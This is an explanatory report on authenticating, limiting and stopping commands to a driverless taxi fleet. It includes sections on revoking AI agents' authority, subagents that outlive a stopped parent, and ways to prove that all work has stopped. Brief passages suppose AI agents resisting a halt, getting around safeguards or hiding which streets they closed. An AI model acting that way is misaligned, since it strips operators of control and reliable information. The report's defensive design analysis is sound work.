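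Some of the pieces already exist. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access to online services, includes a way to revoke a particular token. An Internet-Draft, Global Token Revocation, would let one request revoke all of a user's tokens. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), a paper on the services that connect agents to tools, cites the draft's sixth revision, from 25 February 2026, as work in progress. Internet-Drafts expire after six months, so that revision would have expired in August.

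Another individual draft, *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2025), has expired, and the related draft with the one-hour tokens was due to expire in July 2026. An expired proposal may still be good, but an operator that builds on one author's draft may end up maintaining it alone.

*Delegation Without Trust* compared nine existing standards and techniques with a list of security requirements. None fully met the requirement that a revocation promptly reach every point that checks permissions. The assessment is based on the authors' own reading of the specifications, and they work for VotalAI, which sells a product in this area. Even so, it fits with Okta's warning about tokens that remain valid after the switch is used.

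### Agents that keep running after the first one stops

An agent that has delegated work can leave other agents running when it stops. Reid and colleagues describe a supervisor agent that is shut down after launching several subagents, which carry on with nobody overseeing them. They recommend that interrupting the parent also interrupt its subagents. In a taxi fleet, the agent that reads emails might have assigned a second agent to draw the closed area and a third to send it to the vehicles, so stopping the first would not necessarily prevent the closure.

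Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show how a stop could appear to succeed but fail. In their example, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process exit. But the queue already has the message, so another agent picks it up and completes the reservation.

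The three signs are accurate, but none of them proves that all the work has stopped. A cancellation in MCP or A2A, common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, is a request to stop and does not guarantee that all the underlying work has ended. Revoking a token does not necessarily cancel a second token derived from it, or stop a job that no longer needs one. The end of one process does not prove that any other process has ended.

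Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, describes an "enforcement gap" between what agent frameworks' stop controls are supposed to enforce and what they actually enforce, and provides a software gate to close it. Zhu and Wang also cite tests of framework controls in which tasks kept running after being cancelled or timing out, and actions ran twice.

#### Tracing and limiting delegated authority

Stopping an agent's delegates requires knowing which processes they are. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that a system for interrupting groups of agents must reliably track every process that an agent has started or delegated elsewhere. It also calls for a safe way to resume the work if the interruption proves unjustified. It adds that some automated systems may need the power to stop agents because people cannot react fast enough.

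A record of delegation is easier to use if each agent can pass on only part of its own authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires that a subagent's permissions and scope lie within its parent's, that its budget not exceed what the parent has left, and that its authority end no later than the parent's. If the parent may close ten streets before 15:00, it cannot give two subagents six closures each, and neither subagent can close a street at 15:01. A subagent that needs more authority must get a new grant from someone entitled to give it.

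The condition on end times also keeps lease times from adding up. Suppose an agent grants its subagent a five-minute lease just before its own five-minute lease runs out, and the subagent does the same for a subagent of its own. The last agent could keep its authority for almost 15 minutes after the operator stopped renewing the first lease. If no lease may outlast the one above it, all three leases end within five minutes.

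A related method requires the parent to prove regularly that it is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme that does this, called heartbeat-bound credentials. When the parent stops sending proofs, its subagents lose their authority after a limited time, called the zombie window. This limit holds only if the scheme's assumptions about timing and keys are correct. A crash of the parent also stops its subagents, even if they are doing useful work.

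#### Revoking authority down the chain

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also proposes a "legal kill switch" in which an operator who revokes an agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of subagents. As with revoked tokens, the stop does not depend on the agent's cooperation, because other parties refuse the old credential, or a copy of it, once they learn of the revocation. How quickly the stop takes effect depends on how quickly they learn of it.

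*Delegation Without Trust* reports a small-scale working version of such a stop, a broker program that sits between agents and their tools and checks every call. When somebody revokes a token, the broker also refuses the tokens derived from it, and it passed a test of this. It also limits what a compromised subagent can do before anybody notices. In 2,000 simulated cases, a subagent with its parent's full credentials could carry out any of 8,100 actions, whereas one behind the broker could carry out 1.5 on average. The broker does not protect against an attacker who can impersonate the machine to which a token belongs, and it has not yet been tested with a live model.

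Cancelling everything below an agent can remove too much authority if an agent beneath it also gets authority from another source. Suppose the agent that draws maps works for both the emergency team and the roadworks team. If the emergency agent misbehaves and the operator revokes everything beneath it, the roadworks team loses the map agent too. *VERA* (2026) addresses this by treating delegation as a network of links. Revoking one link should remove only the authority that depended on it and leave any authority the agent holds through other valid links.

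That is fair to the roadworks team, but unless the system records which authority each piece of work relies on, the mapmaker could finish the emergency agent's closure under the roadworks team's authority. Zhu and Wang would let shared work continue only if the system explicitly moves it to a current authority that is sufficient by itself.

Revocation is also harder when an operator replaces an agent, runs two copies of it, or restores it from a backup made before the revocation. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* proposes giving each generation of an agent its own identity, limiting the total authority of all the agent's copies, and preventing a restored version from reusing its old permissions. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose tying each agent to an accountable person through permission that expires at a set time. A copy that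 nobody remembered to revoke would then still lose its authority when its permission expired.

### Proving that everything has stopped

Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that an authority can cause no further effects. The operator first retires the authority centrally, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service then sets up a "fence", after which it refuses any action that relies on the retired authority. The service also reports what it accepted before the fence and which messages it has sent to or received from other services. A separate checker then compares the reports.

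Two services can each report that they have nothing left to do while a message is still on its way from one to the other, so the checker has to match every message that one service sent with one that another received and dealt with. It then returns one of three results: the authority is finished, it is still live, or the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as evidence that the authority is finished. If a service cannot provide a fence, an expiry time or a final receipt, the checker can never confirm that the authority is finished for work that went through that service.

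In tests, cancelling a task did not prevent an action that the agent had already scheduled, in either of two runs. Retiring the authority without setting up fences did not prevent it either. With the authority retired and fences set up, the services rejected the action in two runs, including after a restart and when it came from an out-of-date process. These few runs used no outside providers, so they support the logic of the procedure but do not show how it would perform with commercial services, which may refuse to set up fences.

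Even a complete stop does not undo the agent's earlier actions. Elm Street stays closed until somebody reopens it, and whoever runs the taxi control system needs a log of the agent's closures to find them all. Stopping the agent partway through a sequence of actions can also be dangerous. If the operator cuts it off after it has cancelled an old closure but before it has sent the corrected one, taxis may drive towards the fire. The operator therefore also needs milder measures, such as a limit on closures per hour or a pause that lets the current change finish.

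Measured stopping times are scarce. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* took about 2.6 microseconds to decide whether to allow a call, but that covers only one check on a laptop, after the revocation has reached the broker. Howlett's half second and Aylward's hour are design limits, and Okta's page gives no time. An operator would have to measure its own system, for instance by stopping 1,000 test agents that have queued some work and delegated some to subagents. The useful figure is the time from the stop order to the last action any service accepts from the agents or their subagents, because work an agent left behind can continue after the agent reports that it has stopped.

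## Preventing mistakes and abuse by authorised issuers

Signature and replay checks cannot catch a wrong order from a genuine dispatcher, who may be mistaken, lying, acting under threat or exceeding their legal power. Other people therefore need to be able to refuse or reverse the order, and there need to be limits on what it can do in the meantime.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning that a ballistic missile was approaching and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency management agency had sent it during an exercise, through the agency's own alert software.

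*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the report of the state's official inquiry, states that a colleague started the drill at 8:06 a.m. by playing a recorded warning over the phone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the live alert's words "this is not a drill", according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony from an official of the FCC, the US communications regulator. The employee reported hearing only the second phrase. The employee then chose the live alert instead of the test alert from the software's menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

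Oliveira recommended that the confirmation message name the alert about to go out. That would help someone who had picked the wrong line of the menu, but someone who believes a missile is coming will confirm the alert however clear the message is. Requiring a second officer's approval would have been more useful. The rest of the staff on duty clearly heard that it was an exercise, and McGinnis concluded that this requirement would have prevented the alert. Nobody further along could stop it, because the four nationwide phone carriers transmitted it within seconds and they have no discretion to question an alert.

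The agency knew about the mistake within about a minute, but phones did not receive a correction until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. Staff cancelled the alert at 8:13, which kept it from reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already seen it. The agency's first public notice was a tweet at 8:20.

Oliveira attributes part of the delay to a mistaken belief that the agency had to consult FEMA, the federal emergency agency, before sending a correction. The calls took only about four minutes, from an official's first attempt at 8:26 to FEMA's agreement at 8:30. The lack of a prepared correction probably caused more of the delay. Staff had practised the missile checklist 26 times, but it had no step for a false alert. The correction went out 13 minutes after an official logged in to write it. The agency's planners had already pointed out that the checklist needed an "all clear"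 message.

The agency suspended its drills, began requiring two people for tests and live alerts, and set up a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). By 24 January it had also added an "all clear" option to the software's menu. Three years later, the local broadcaster KHON2 reported that the two-person rule and a prewritten correction were in place.

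A taxi operator could prepare in the same way by writing and testing the message that reopens a street before anyone closes one by mistake. Correcting mistakes quickly also matters for trust. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress that the false alert had damaged the credibility of alerts, which could be dangerous in a real emergency. Similarly, an operator that has acted on two mistaken closures may hesitate to act on a genuine one.

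### Deliberate misuse by insiders and officials

Two Los Angeles transportation engineers, Gabriel Murillo and Kartik Patel, admitted illegally accessing the city's traffic control computer in August 2006 and disconnecting four signal control boxes. They did this hours before industrial action by the engineers' association. Prosecutors reported no accidents, but the signals took four days to recover fully, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Traffic engineers admit hacking* (2008). SC Magazine reported that prosecutors alleged Murillo had also found a way to stop other managers from undoing the changes.

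The city had tried to block access during the dispute, according to Automotive Fleet (2009), so the two men were insiders but may not have been using valid permissions that day. If the allegation about the managers is true, it explains much of why the repair took four days. Anyone who can cancel an order needs access that the issuer of the order cannot remove.

An abuse at the FBI, which lasted much longer and involved no hacking, shows what can happen when a claim of urgency replaces the normal checks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FBI staff began sending phone companies "exigent letters", which cited an emergency, asked for records at once and promised that a subpoena would follow.

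The Justice Department's inspector general found that one FBI unit issued at least 722 of these letters between March 2003 and November 2006, covering more than 2,000 phone numbers (Fine, 2010, *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*). Many involved no emergency, and in most cases nobody had sought the promised subpoena. Staff signed letters knowing this. Some said they thought somebody else had reviewed the letters, and others said that they had inherited the practice or that the companies accepted it.

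The letters requesting phone records really did come from the FBI, so authenticating them would have changed nothing. The phone companies could have refused, but their employees worked inside the FBI unit, where FBI staff regarded them as part of the team. Employees of all three companies sometimes wrote the letters for FBI staff to sign. The unit also requested records on at least 3,500 numbers without any letter, by email, by phone, in person and on Post-it notes. A taxi operator that placed its staff in a police dispatch centre would receive orders faster, but those staff might gradually stop questioning the orders.

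An issuer can also exceed its legal power openly. On 15 January 2019, during protests, Zimbabwe's internet providers cut off the whole country on the orders of the state security minister. Econet, the largest provider, told customers it was "obliged to act when directed to do so", according to Kubatana's *The Internet Shutdown* (2019). Six days later the High Court suspended the order. The Sun (Malaysia) (2019) quoted the judge as saying, "The minister had no authority to make that directive." The law gave such powers to the minister who administered it, and the president had reserved that role for himself the previous October.

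As with the US directive of June 2026, nobody seems to have doubted that the order was real. Unlike the basis for that directive, the rule on who held the power in Zimbabwe was in a published legal instrument, so an up-to-date list of entitled issuers would have shown the problem. A provider might still have been afraid to refuse a security minister during a crackdown. The court also did not decide whether the law allowed anyone to shut down the internet, and Kubatana reports that the government continued to claim it could, provided the right official gave the order.

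### Requiring several people to approve

The simplest way to require two approvals is to have the receiver reject any command without valid signatures from two different people on its list. A threshold signature achieves the same result with a single signature. Each signer holds a share of one private key, and a minimum number of signers, the threshold, must cooperate to sign.

Splitting a key relies on simple geometry. Suppose the key is the number 5, and two of three supervisors must approve each order. The person setting up the system draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and gives each supervisor one point on it: (1, 8), (2, 11) or (3, 14). Any two supervisors can combine their points to work out the line and find where it crosses the axis. A supervisor with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point can cross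 the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, but the principle is the same.

If the supervisors pooled their points to recover the key, whoever saw it could sign alone from then on. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a way to avoid this. Each supervisor uses their point to compute part of a signature, and two rounds of messages produce the parts needed for a complete signature. Nobody has to reassemble the key, and the taxi needs only one public key to check the signature.

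This method has drawbacks for a fleet. The finished signature doesn't show which supervisors took part, so a separate record is needed. It is also a Schnorr signature, whereas the US standard for V2X messages requires ECDSA. Threshold methods for ECDSA exist but are more complicated. NIST, the US standards institute, is still collecting candidate threshold schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) sets out its requirements, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October 2026. For a city starting now, two ordinary signatures would be easier to set up and would also identify who approved the command.

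Either method makes misuse less likely, and with spare signers it can also make the system more reliable. Suppose each signer independently has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable and a 1 per cent chance of being compromised. If an order needs two of three signers, all three are reachable 72.9 per cent of the time (0.9³) and exactly two are reachable 24.3 per cent of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so enough signers are reachable 97.2 per cent of the time. The same calculation with 1 per cent gives a chance of about 0.03 per cent that enough signers are compromised to issue a false order.

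| Signatures needed | Enough signers reachable | Enough signers compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 90% | 1% |
| Two of two | 81% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | about 0.03% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | about 0.001% |

A two-person rule with only two people on shift would therefore block about one genuine order in five. Adding a third person who can approve reduces that to about one in 36 but slightly raises the risk of misuse. Splitting approval also protects a dispatcher who is being threatened, because the person threatening them has to reach a second signer too.

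### When signers are not independent

These figures are too optimistic if one event can affect several signers. Connolly and colleagues note that threshold schemes generally assume an attacker cannot corrupt enough signers to reach the threshold. If all the supervisors approve orders through the same software, an attacker who takes over that software may control all their approvals.

Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance of such a takeover, in addition to the separate risk to each signer. If two of three signers must approve an order, the chance of a false order rises from about 0.03 to 0.13 per cent. With three of five, it rises from about 0.001 to 0.101 per cent, roughly a hundredfold, so the two extra signers and the higher threshold add very little protection. A shared office also threatens availability, because one power cut or evacuation can make every signer unreachable.

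A shared superior is harder to guard against with technology. If the chief orders a closure as a favour to a friend, two subordinates who depend on the chief for promotion may both sign. People also relax when they know someone else is checking, as some of the FBI staff did. The second signer should therefore check separate evidence, such as another emergency call or a camera at the junction, and preferably report to a different superior. In Hawaii, a second officer would have helped because the others on duty had understood the recording correctly, but not if the recording had misled them all.

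Gathering signatures takes time, mostly because people have to notice the request, read it and decide. If the system sends the request to everyone at once, it waits only until enough of them have signed. If three supervisors would answer after 20, 50 and 180 seconds, a two-of-three rule takes 50 seconds, while a rule requiring all three takes 180. California's two-minute limit doesn't cover this delay, because the two minutes start only when the operator receives the message.

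### Limiting the damage of a wrong order

Other remedies assume that a wrong order will sometimes get through. The table compares them for a dispatcher's order to close a street.

| Remedy | Effect on a wrong order | Cost in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | One person can close a block but not a district | A fast-spreading fire may need a larger closure than one person may order |
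| Automatic expiry | The closure ends even if nobody notices the mistake | Somebody has to extend it while the fire burns |
| Easier rules for stopping than for resuming | One person cannot send taxis back into danger | A mistaken closure may take longer to lift |
| Records the issuer cannot alter | Investigators can find out who ordered what, and why | Seconds, if software fills in most of the record |
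| Notice to those affected | A hospital can report that its entrance is closed | It may reveal the location of a police operation |
| Later review | Officials can correct bad practices and punish misuse | None at the time, but it comes too late for that order |

Stopping should be easier than resuming when a needless stop does little harm. The AIGCSEP proposal for AI agents follows this rule by requiring the same authority or a higher one to lift a suspension. But the Los Angeles engineers did their damage by disconnecting equipment, and Hawaii needed a faster way to withdraw an order. A better rule is to require more approval for whichever action would do more harm if wrong. For example, one supervisor might be enough to reopen a street outside a hospital when the fire crew confirms it is working elsewhere. Reopening the street beside the fire should also need the crew's agreement.

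Records matter most when misuse is secret. Because FBI staff kept poor records, Fine could not establish how many informal requests they had made. Signed orders help because the operator can keep copies that the dispatcher cannot change. But a signature does not record the reason for an order, so the operator's software should prompt the dispatcher for the reason and store it outside the dispatcher's control. A short code for the type of incident would be enough at first, as long as a reviewer can compare it with the emergency call.

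Making changes visible can expose a problem within hours. In February 2025, an employee of the AI company xAI changed the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without asking anyone. The employee instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could read the instructions and pointed out the change, and xAI reversed it, according to Fortune (2025). The change resembled an order to a fleet in that one person's action affected the answers many people received, though it was not a stop order.

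Being able to see changes does not prevent unauthorised ones. In May 2025, somebody got around xAI's review process and directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. VentureBeat reported that xAI promised to publish all its instructions for Grok, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock. The company did not name the person responsible. Two months later, US lawmakers asked in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) which checks the company had introduced.

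Later review was faster when the people affected knew that something was wrong. Everyone in Hawaii knew about the false alert, and Oliveira finished the inquiry 16 days later. Zimbabwe's internet users also knew at once that something was wrong, and lawyers were in court within a week. The people whose phone records the FBI obtained did not know, and the unit's letters continued for more than three years. FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004 but did not stop it. The FBI ended it only after the inspector general, who did not work for the FBI, published a first report in March 2007. Reviewers should therefore examine a sample of ordinary orders as well as those that lead to complaints.

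A review also has to be able to affect the outcome. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, an order would stay in force during an appeal, so a firm whose system was shut down by mistake might win its appeal only after most of the harm had occurred.

### Acting first and getting approval later

Emergency services can object that nearly all these safeguards delay justified commands. In the extreme case of Hawaii's missile warning, people would have had less than 12 to 15 minutes between the alert and the impact, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense. A two-minute search for a second officer would have taken more than an eighth of that time. A fire crew may have less than two minutes before the first taxi arrives.

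One option is to let a single person issue a small order immediately but require approval for it to continue. The dispatcher, acting alone, could close one block for 20 minutes, and a supervisor would have to approve anything longer or larger. If three supervisors each have an independent 90 per cent chance of being reachable during those 20 minutes, at least one will be reachable 99.9 per cent of the time. A justified closure would then rarely lapse for lack of approval, and a mistaken one would end after 20 minutes unless a supervisor mistakenly approved it.

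The exigent letters, which also promised that the proper paperwork would follow, show how this can go wrong. When the paperwork did not follow, nothing happened to the request, and a backlog built up. In 2006 the FBI began issuing "blanket" letters, eventually 11 of them, to cover records it already had, some for more than three years. Fine found all 11 improper, and the law did not allow retroactive approval anyway.

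A fleet could avoid this by making the order lapse automatically if approval does not arrive, and by preventing the dispatcher from reissuing it. The supervisor should have to approve each order individually, with its reason and start time, rather than a month's closures in one batch. Cities in California may have to set these limits themselves, because the state's statute does not.

Approving an order afterwards works if people can reverse it. If a dispatcher closes a street by mistake, taxis take some detours until it reopens, but nobody could undo the 38 minutes of fear in Hawaii. McGinnis said the FCC would recommend that more than one qualified person check a high-impact alert before it goes to a large share of the population. An order that stops all 1,000 taxis wherever they are is more like such an alert than a street closure, so a second person should approve it before it goes out.

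## Deciding what the fleet does with a command it can or cannot verify

An operator may receive an order to stop all 1,000 taxis without being sure it is genuine. The order might have a valid signature but a certificate that expired a day earlier, or it might come in an unsigned email during a real fire. The operator still has to decide how to respond, and stopping the taxis is not always the cautious choice.

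### Why stopping is not always safe

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop. The first is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone nearby can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and stopping usually makes riders safer. But a sudden stop can injure people, so escalators slow down gradually when there is no emergency.

In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and an abrupt halt can release them. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order.

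On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it unless somebody warns the second driver, so a passenger alarm on a modern London Underground train applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform. This works badly if nobody tells the passengers that their alarm was received. At Holland Park station in 2013, a carriage filled with smoke, and about 13 people climbed out onto the track after their alarm seemed to have little effect. A receiver with good reason to delay a stop should at least confirm that the order has arrived.

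The fourth kind is stopping AI agents, whose work is spread over several companies' systems. Halting the work on one system may leave the rest running, and the agent may act to avoid being halted.

A taxi fleet is most like the railway, because a taxi that stops in its lane can be hit from behind or block an ambulance. It is also like the plant, because a taxi on a level crossing has to clear the tracks before it stops. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". An order to stop a fleet needs a similar exception.

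The stopped state also has to last. In July 2013, a crew parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. Firefighters shut that locomotive down while putting out a fire in it, as the railway's instructions directed. The brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

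Perez also describes six ways in which a stop can fail. Each could happen in a taxi fleet:

| Why the stop fails | Perez's example | A comparable failure with taxis |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is too fast and hard to undo | An agent sells a portfolio before its owner can read the confirmations | Taxis enter the closed block before the order arrives |
| The person on the spot has no access | A child is alone with an overheating oven that an agent controls | A bystander sees a taxi approaching a fire hose but cannot command it |
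| The damage outlasts the stop | Desalination plants stay down for days after somebody halts the agent that cut their power | Stranded taxis still need towing after the order ends |
| Evidence is scarce, or the system resists | A system gets around a safeguard and causes a catastrophe | The operator's AI agent hides which streets it has closed |
| No single step justifies a stop | An assistant drifts away from its task one reasonable step at a time | An agent widens a closure street by street |
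| Nobody uses the stop | Pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, though the rules require it | A dispatcher keeps waiting for more information |

### When many driverless taxis stopped at once

Operators have already seen mass halts disrupt cities. Nobody has attributed the following standstills to a forged order, but a successful forgery could have much the same effect.

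On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and the number of these requests caused trouble that day. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its taxis had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

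Waymo (2026) later gave the state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service, a more detailed account. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the taxis coped for hours. At about 5 p.m. the taxis began sending far more requests than usual, and some waited at junctions for an answer. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and told the fleet to park or return to its depots. It announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m. and had taxis back on the roads by Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025).

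Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the taxi drove on by itself, and staff or responders retrieved the other vehicles by hand. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion.

SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, put the number of stalled taxis at over 1,500 in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, though that figure probably counts stops instead of vehicles. SFCTA also reported at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's account well, since 63 is just under 4 per cent of 1,593.

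According to SFCTA, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff and responders also had trouble reaching Waymo, and in one case waited almost an hour. Hoodline (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's executives to ask them to take the taxis off the streets immediately.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having no power, so that taxis there ask for help less often. It also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by priority. The message that marks a region changes the behavior of many taxis at once, so it needs the same protection as an order.

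The next large standstill was in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 taxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the road, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) put the local fleet at more than 1,000. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the taxis, but police reported no injuries. GDN Online reported that the doors opened but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police came, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published 100 days later.

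According to the column, the taxis stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud. A passenger also said customer service had mentioned a network fault. But FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the company had still not published the cause or its repairs. By then, service had partly resumed in Wuhan's outer districts after a four-month gap.

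On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo taxis got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks display, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people there reported losing phone service. Some taxis ran out of power and needed towing, so even standing still was only a temporary option for them.

In November, Waymo acted earlier. It tracked a coming storm, reduced its fleet before floods reached the streets, and paused service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several taxis still got stuck and held up traffic. With a smaller fleet, fewer vehicles can get stuck, but the published accounts do not allow a fair comparison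 with December.

### A rule for doubtful orders

An operator that is unsure whether an order is genuine can weigh the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the order is genuine, F the harm from obeying a false order, and M the harm from ignoring a genuine one.

If the operator obeys, it makes a mistake only when the order is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it ignores the order, the expected cost is p × M. Obeying is better when

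(1 − p) × F < p × M.

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), so the operator should obey when

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose an order tells taxis to avoid one block. A needless detour is a small nuisance, so let F be 1. If the taxis ignore a genuine order, one might drive into a fire scene, so let M be 20. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5 per cent, so the operator should send the taxis around the block even if the order is probably a hoax.

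Now suppose the order tells every taxi to halt in traffic. Events in San Francisco and Wuhan suggest that a needless halt does a lot of harm, so let F be 50 and keep M at 20. The threshold rises to 50/70, or about 71 per cent. An unsigned email might be enough evidence to justify the detour but not the halt.

These costs are illustrative, and the second result depends heavily on M. If ignoring a genuine order to halt would cost 100, for example because somebody has taken control of the taxis' steering, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. If it would cost only 5, the threshold rises to 91 per cent. The operator should therefore agree on rough costs with the city beforehand, since nobody will estimate them well during an emergency.

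The city should take part in this decision because a mistake can harm people other than the operator. When a company obeys a false order to halt, it loses some fares, but the patient in a delayed ambulance suffers the most harm. An operator that considered only its own losses, including California's penalties for violating a closure, would obey too readily.

### Attackers respond to the rule

The rule treats p as a fact about the message, but p also depends on what the operator is known to accept. Suppose a city sends 200 genuine closure orders a month and impostors send 10 forgeries that look just as good. About 95 per cent of the orders are genuine, so the operator obeys them all. Impostors learn that any plausible email works and send more. At 4,000 forgeries a month, only 200 in 4,200 orders are genuine, or about 5 per cent, which is the threshold for a detour. For a halt, 80 forgeries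 a month would reach the threshold.

The general limit is M/F forgeries for each genuine order, which is 20 for the detour and 0.4 for the halt. Senders can learn from how the fleet responds, so an operator should estimate how many forgeries a policy would attract before choosing it, rather than judge each message in isolation.

The operator can perhaps be somewhat lax about small requests, since impostors gain little from causing a detour. But some people need little incentive, as the frequent misuse of Poland's railway stop signal shows. And although one false closure causes a delay of only a few minutes, 100 of them could seal off a district, so the operator should limit how many unverified closures can be in force at once.

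An impostor can also send a forged closure order during a real storm, when staff expect such orders and have less time to check them, so it looks more likely to be genuine than it would on a quiet night. Signatures keep out most forgeries, however plausible the timing. With signatures in place, the rule is needed mainly for doubtful cases, such as a lapsed certificate or a county that has no keys yet.

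### Choosing among four responses

Obeying and ignoring are not the only options.

| Response | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Obey at once | The order passes every check, or obeying it is cheap | A stolen key or a genuine issuer's mistake gets through |
| Take a limited, reversible step while checking | The order is doubtful and delay would be costly | Many small steps can add up to a large disruption |
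| Refer the order to a person | The order is unusual and there is time to ask | Staff may receive too many questions at once |
| Refuse and report | The order fails a basic check, or exceeds the issuer's scope | A genuine issuer loses time |

The limited step is often the best choice for an order to halt. The operator could stop accepting new passengers and have taxis near the reported danger pull over where it is safe, while somebody calls the dispatch centre. Suppose this causes 2 units of harm if the order is false and 5 if it is genuine, because of the delay, while ignoring a genuine order causes 20.

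If p is 50 per cent, the expected loss is 25 for halting everything, 10 for ignoring the order and 3.5 for taking the limited step. With these numbers, the limited step has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between about 12 and 91 per cent. Above that range, checking takes too long, and below it the order is too unlikely to be genuine to justify even a small disruption. The calculation assumes that the phone call correctly establishes whether the order is genuine.

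The call has to come before the drastic step, but staff on Taiwan's railway called after the trains had stopped. California's two-minute deadline leaves time for one short call if the operator already has the right number.

The "suspend" level for AI agents in the AIGCSEP proposal is a limited step of this kind because it keeps the agent's state. It is reversible only if the paused work can wait.

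Regulators can also limit a stop to part of a service. In November 2026, California's DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. It then paused its US freeway service, which it had offered in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The DMV's order applied only to the kind of road where the problem had occurred.

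Referring doubts to a person failed in San Francisco because so many taxis requested help at once. If all 829 taxis requested confirmation of the same order and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 remote agents would need about six minutes to answer them all, even if they did nothing else. Koopman, a specialist in driverless vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same point to ABC7 San Francisco about a hundred stranded cars. But with an order to a fleet, the only thing to check is whether the dispatcher sent it, so the operator's control centre should check once and send the result to every taxi.

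A fleet that refuses a command should reply to the sender, as Dutch traffic signals reply to ambulances. A genuine dispatcher who learns within seconds that an order has failed can call the operator. The reply should include a number to call but not reveal which check failed, since an impostor could learn from that. The operator should also warn the dispatch centre named in the order and any other fleets in the city, since those fleets may have received the same forgery.

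### When the fleet loses contact

A taxi that receives no command has nothing to verify, so it needs a separate plan. Railways long treated a missing signal as a warning. A London railway's 1898 rules required a driver who ran over a small explosive warning charge on the rail to stop, and then to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Many chemical plants are also built so that a lost signal moves the process towards its safe state.

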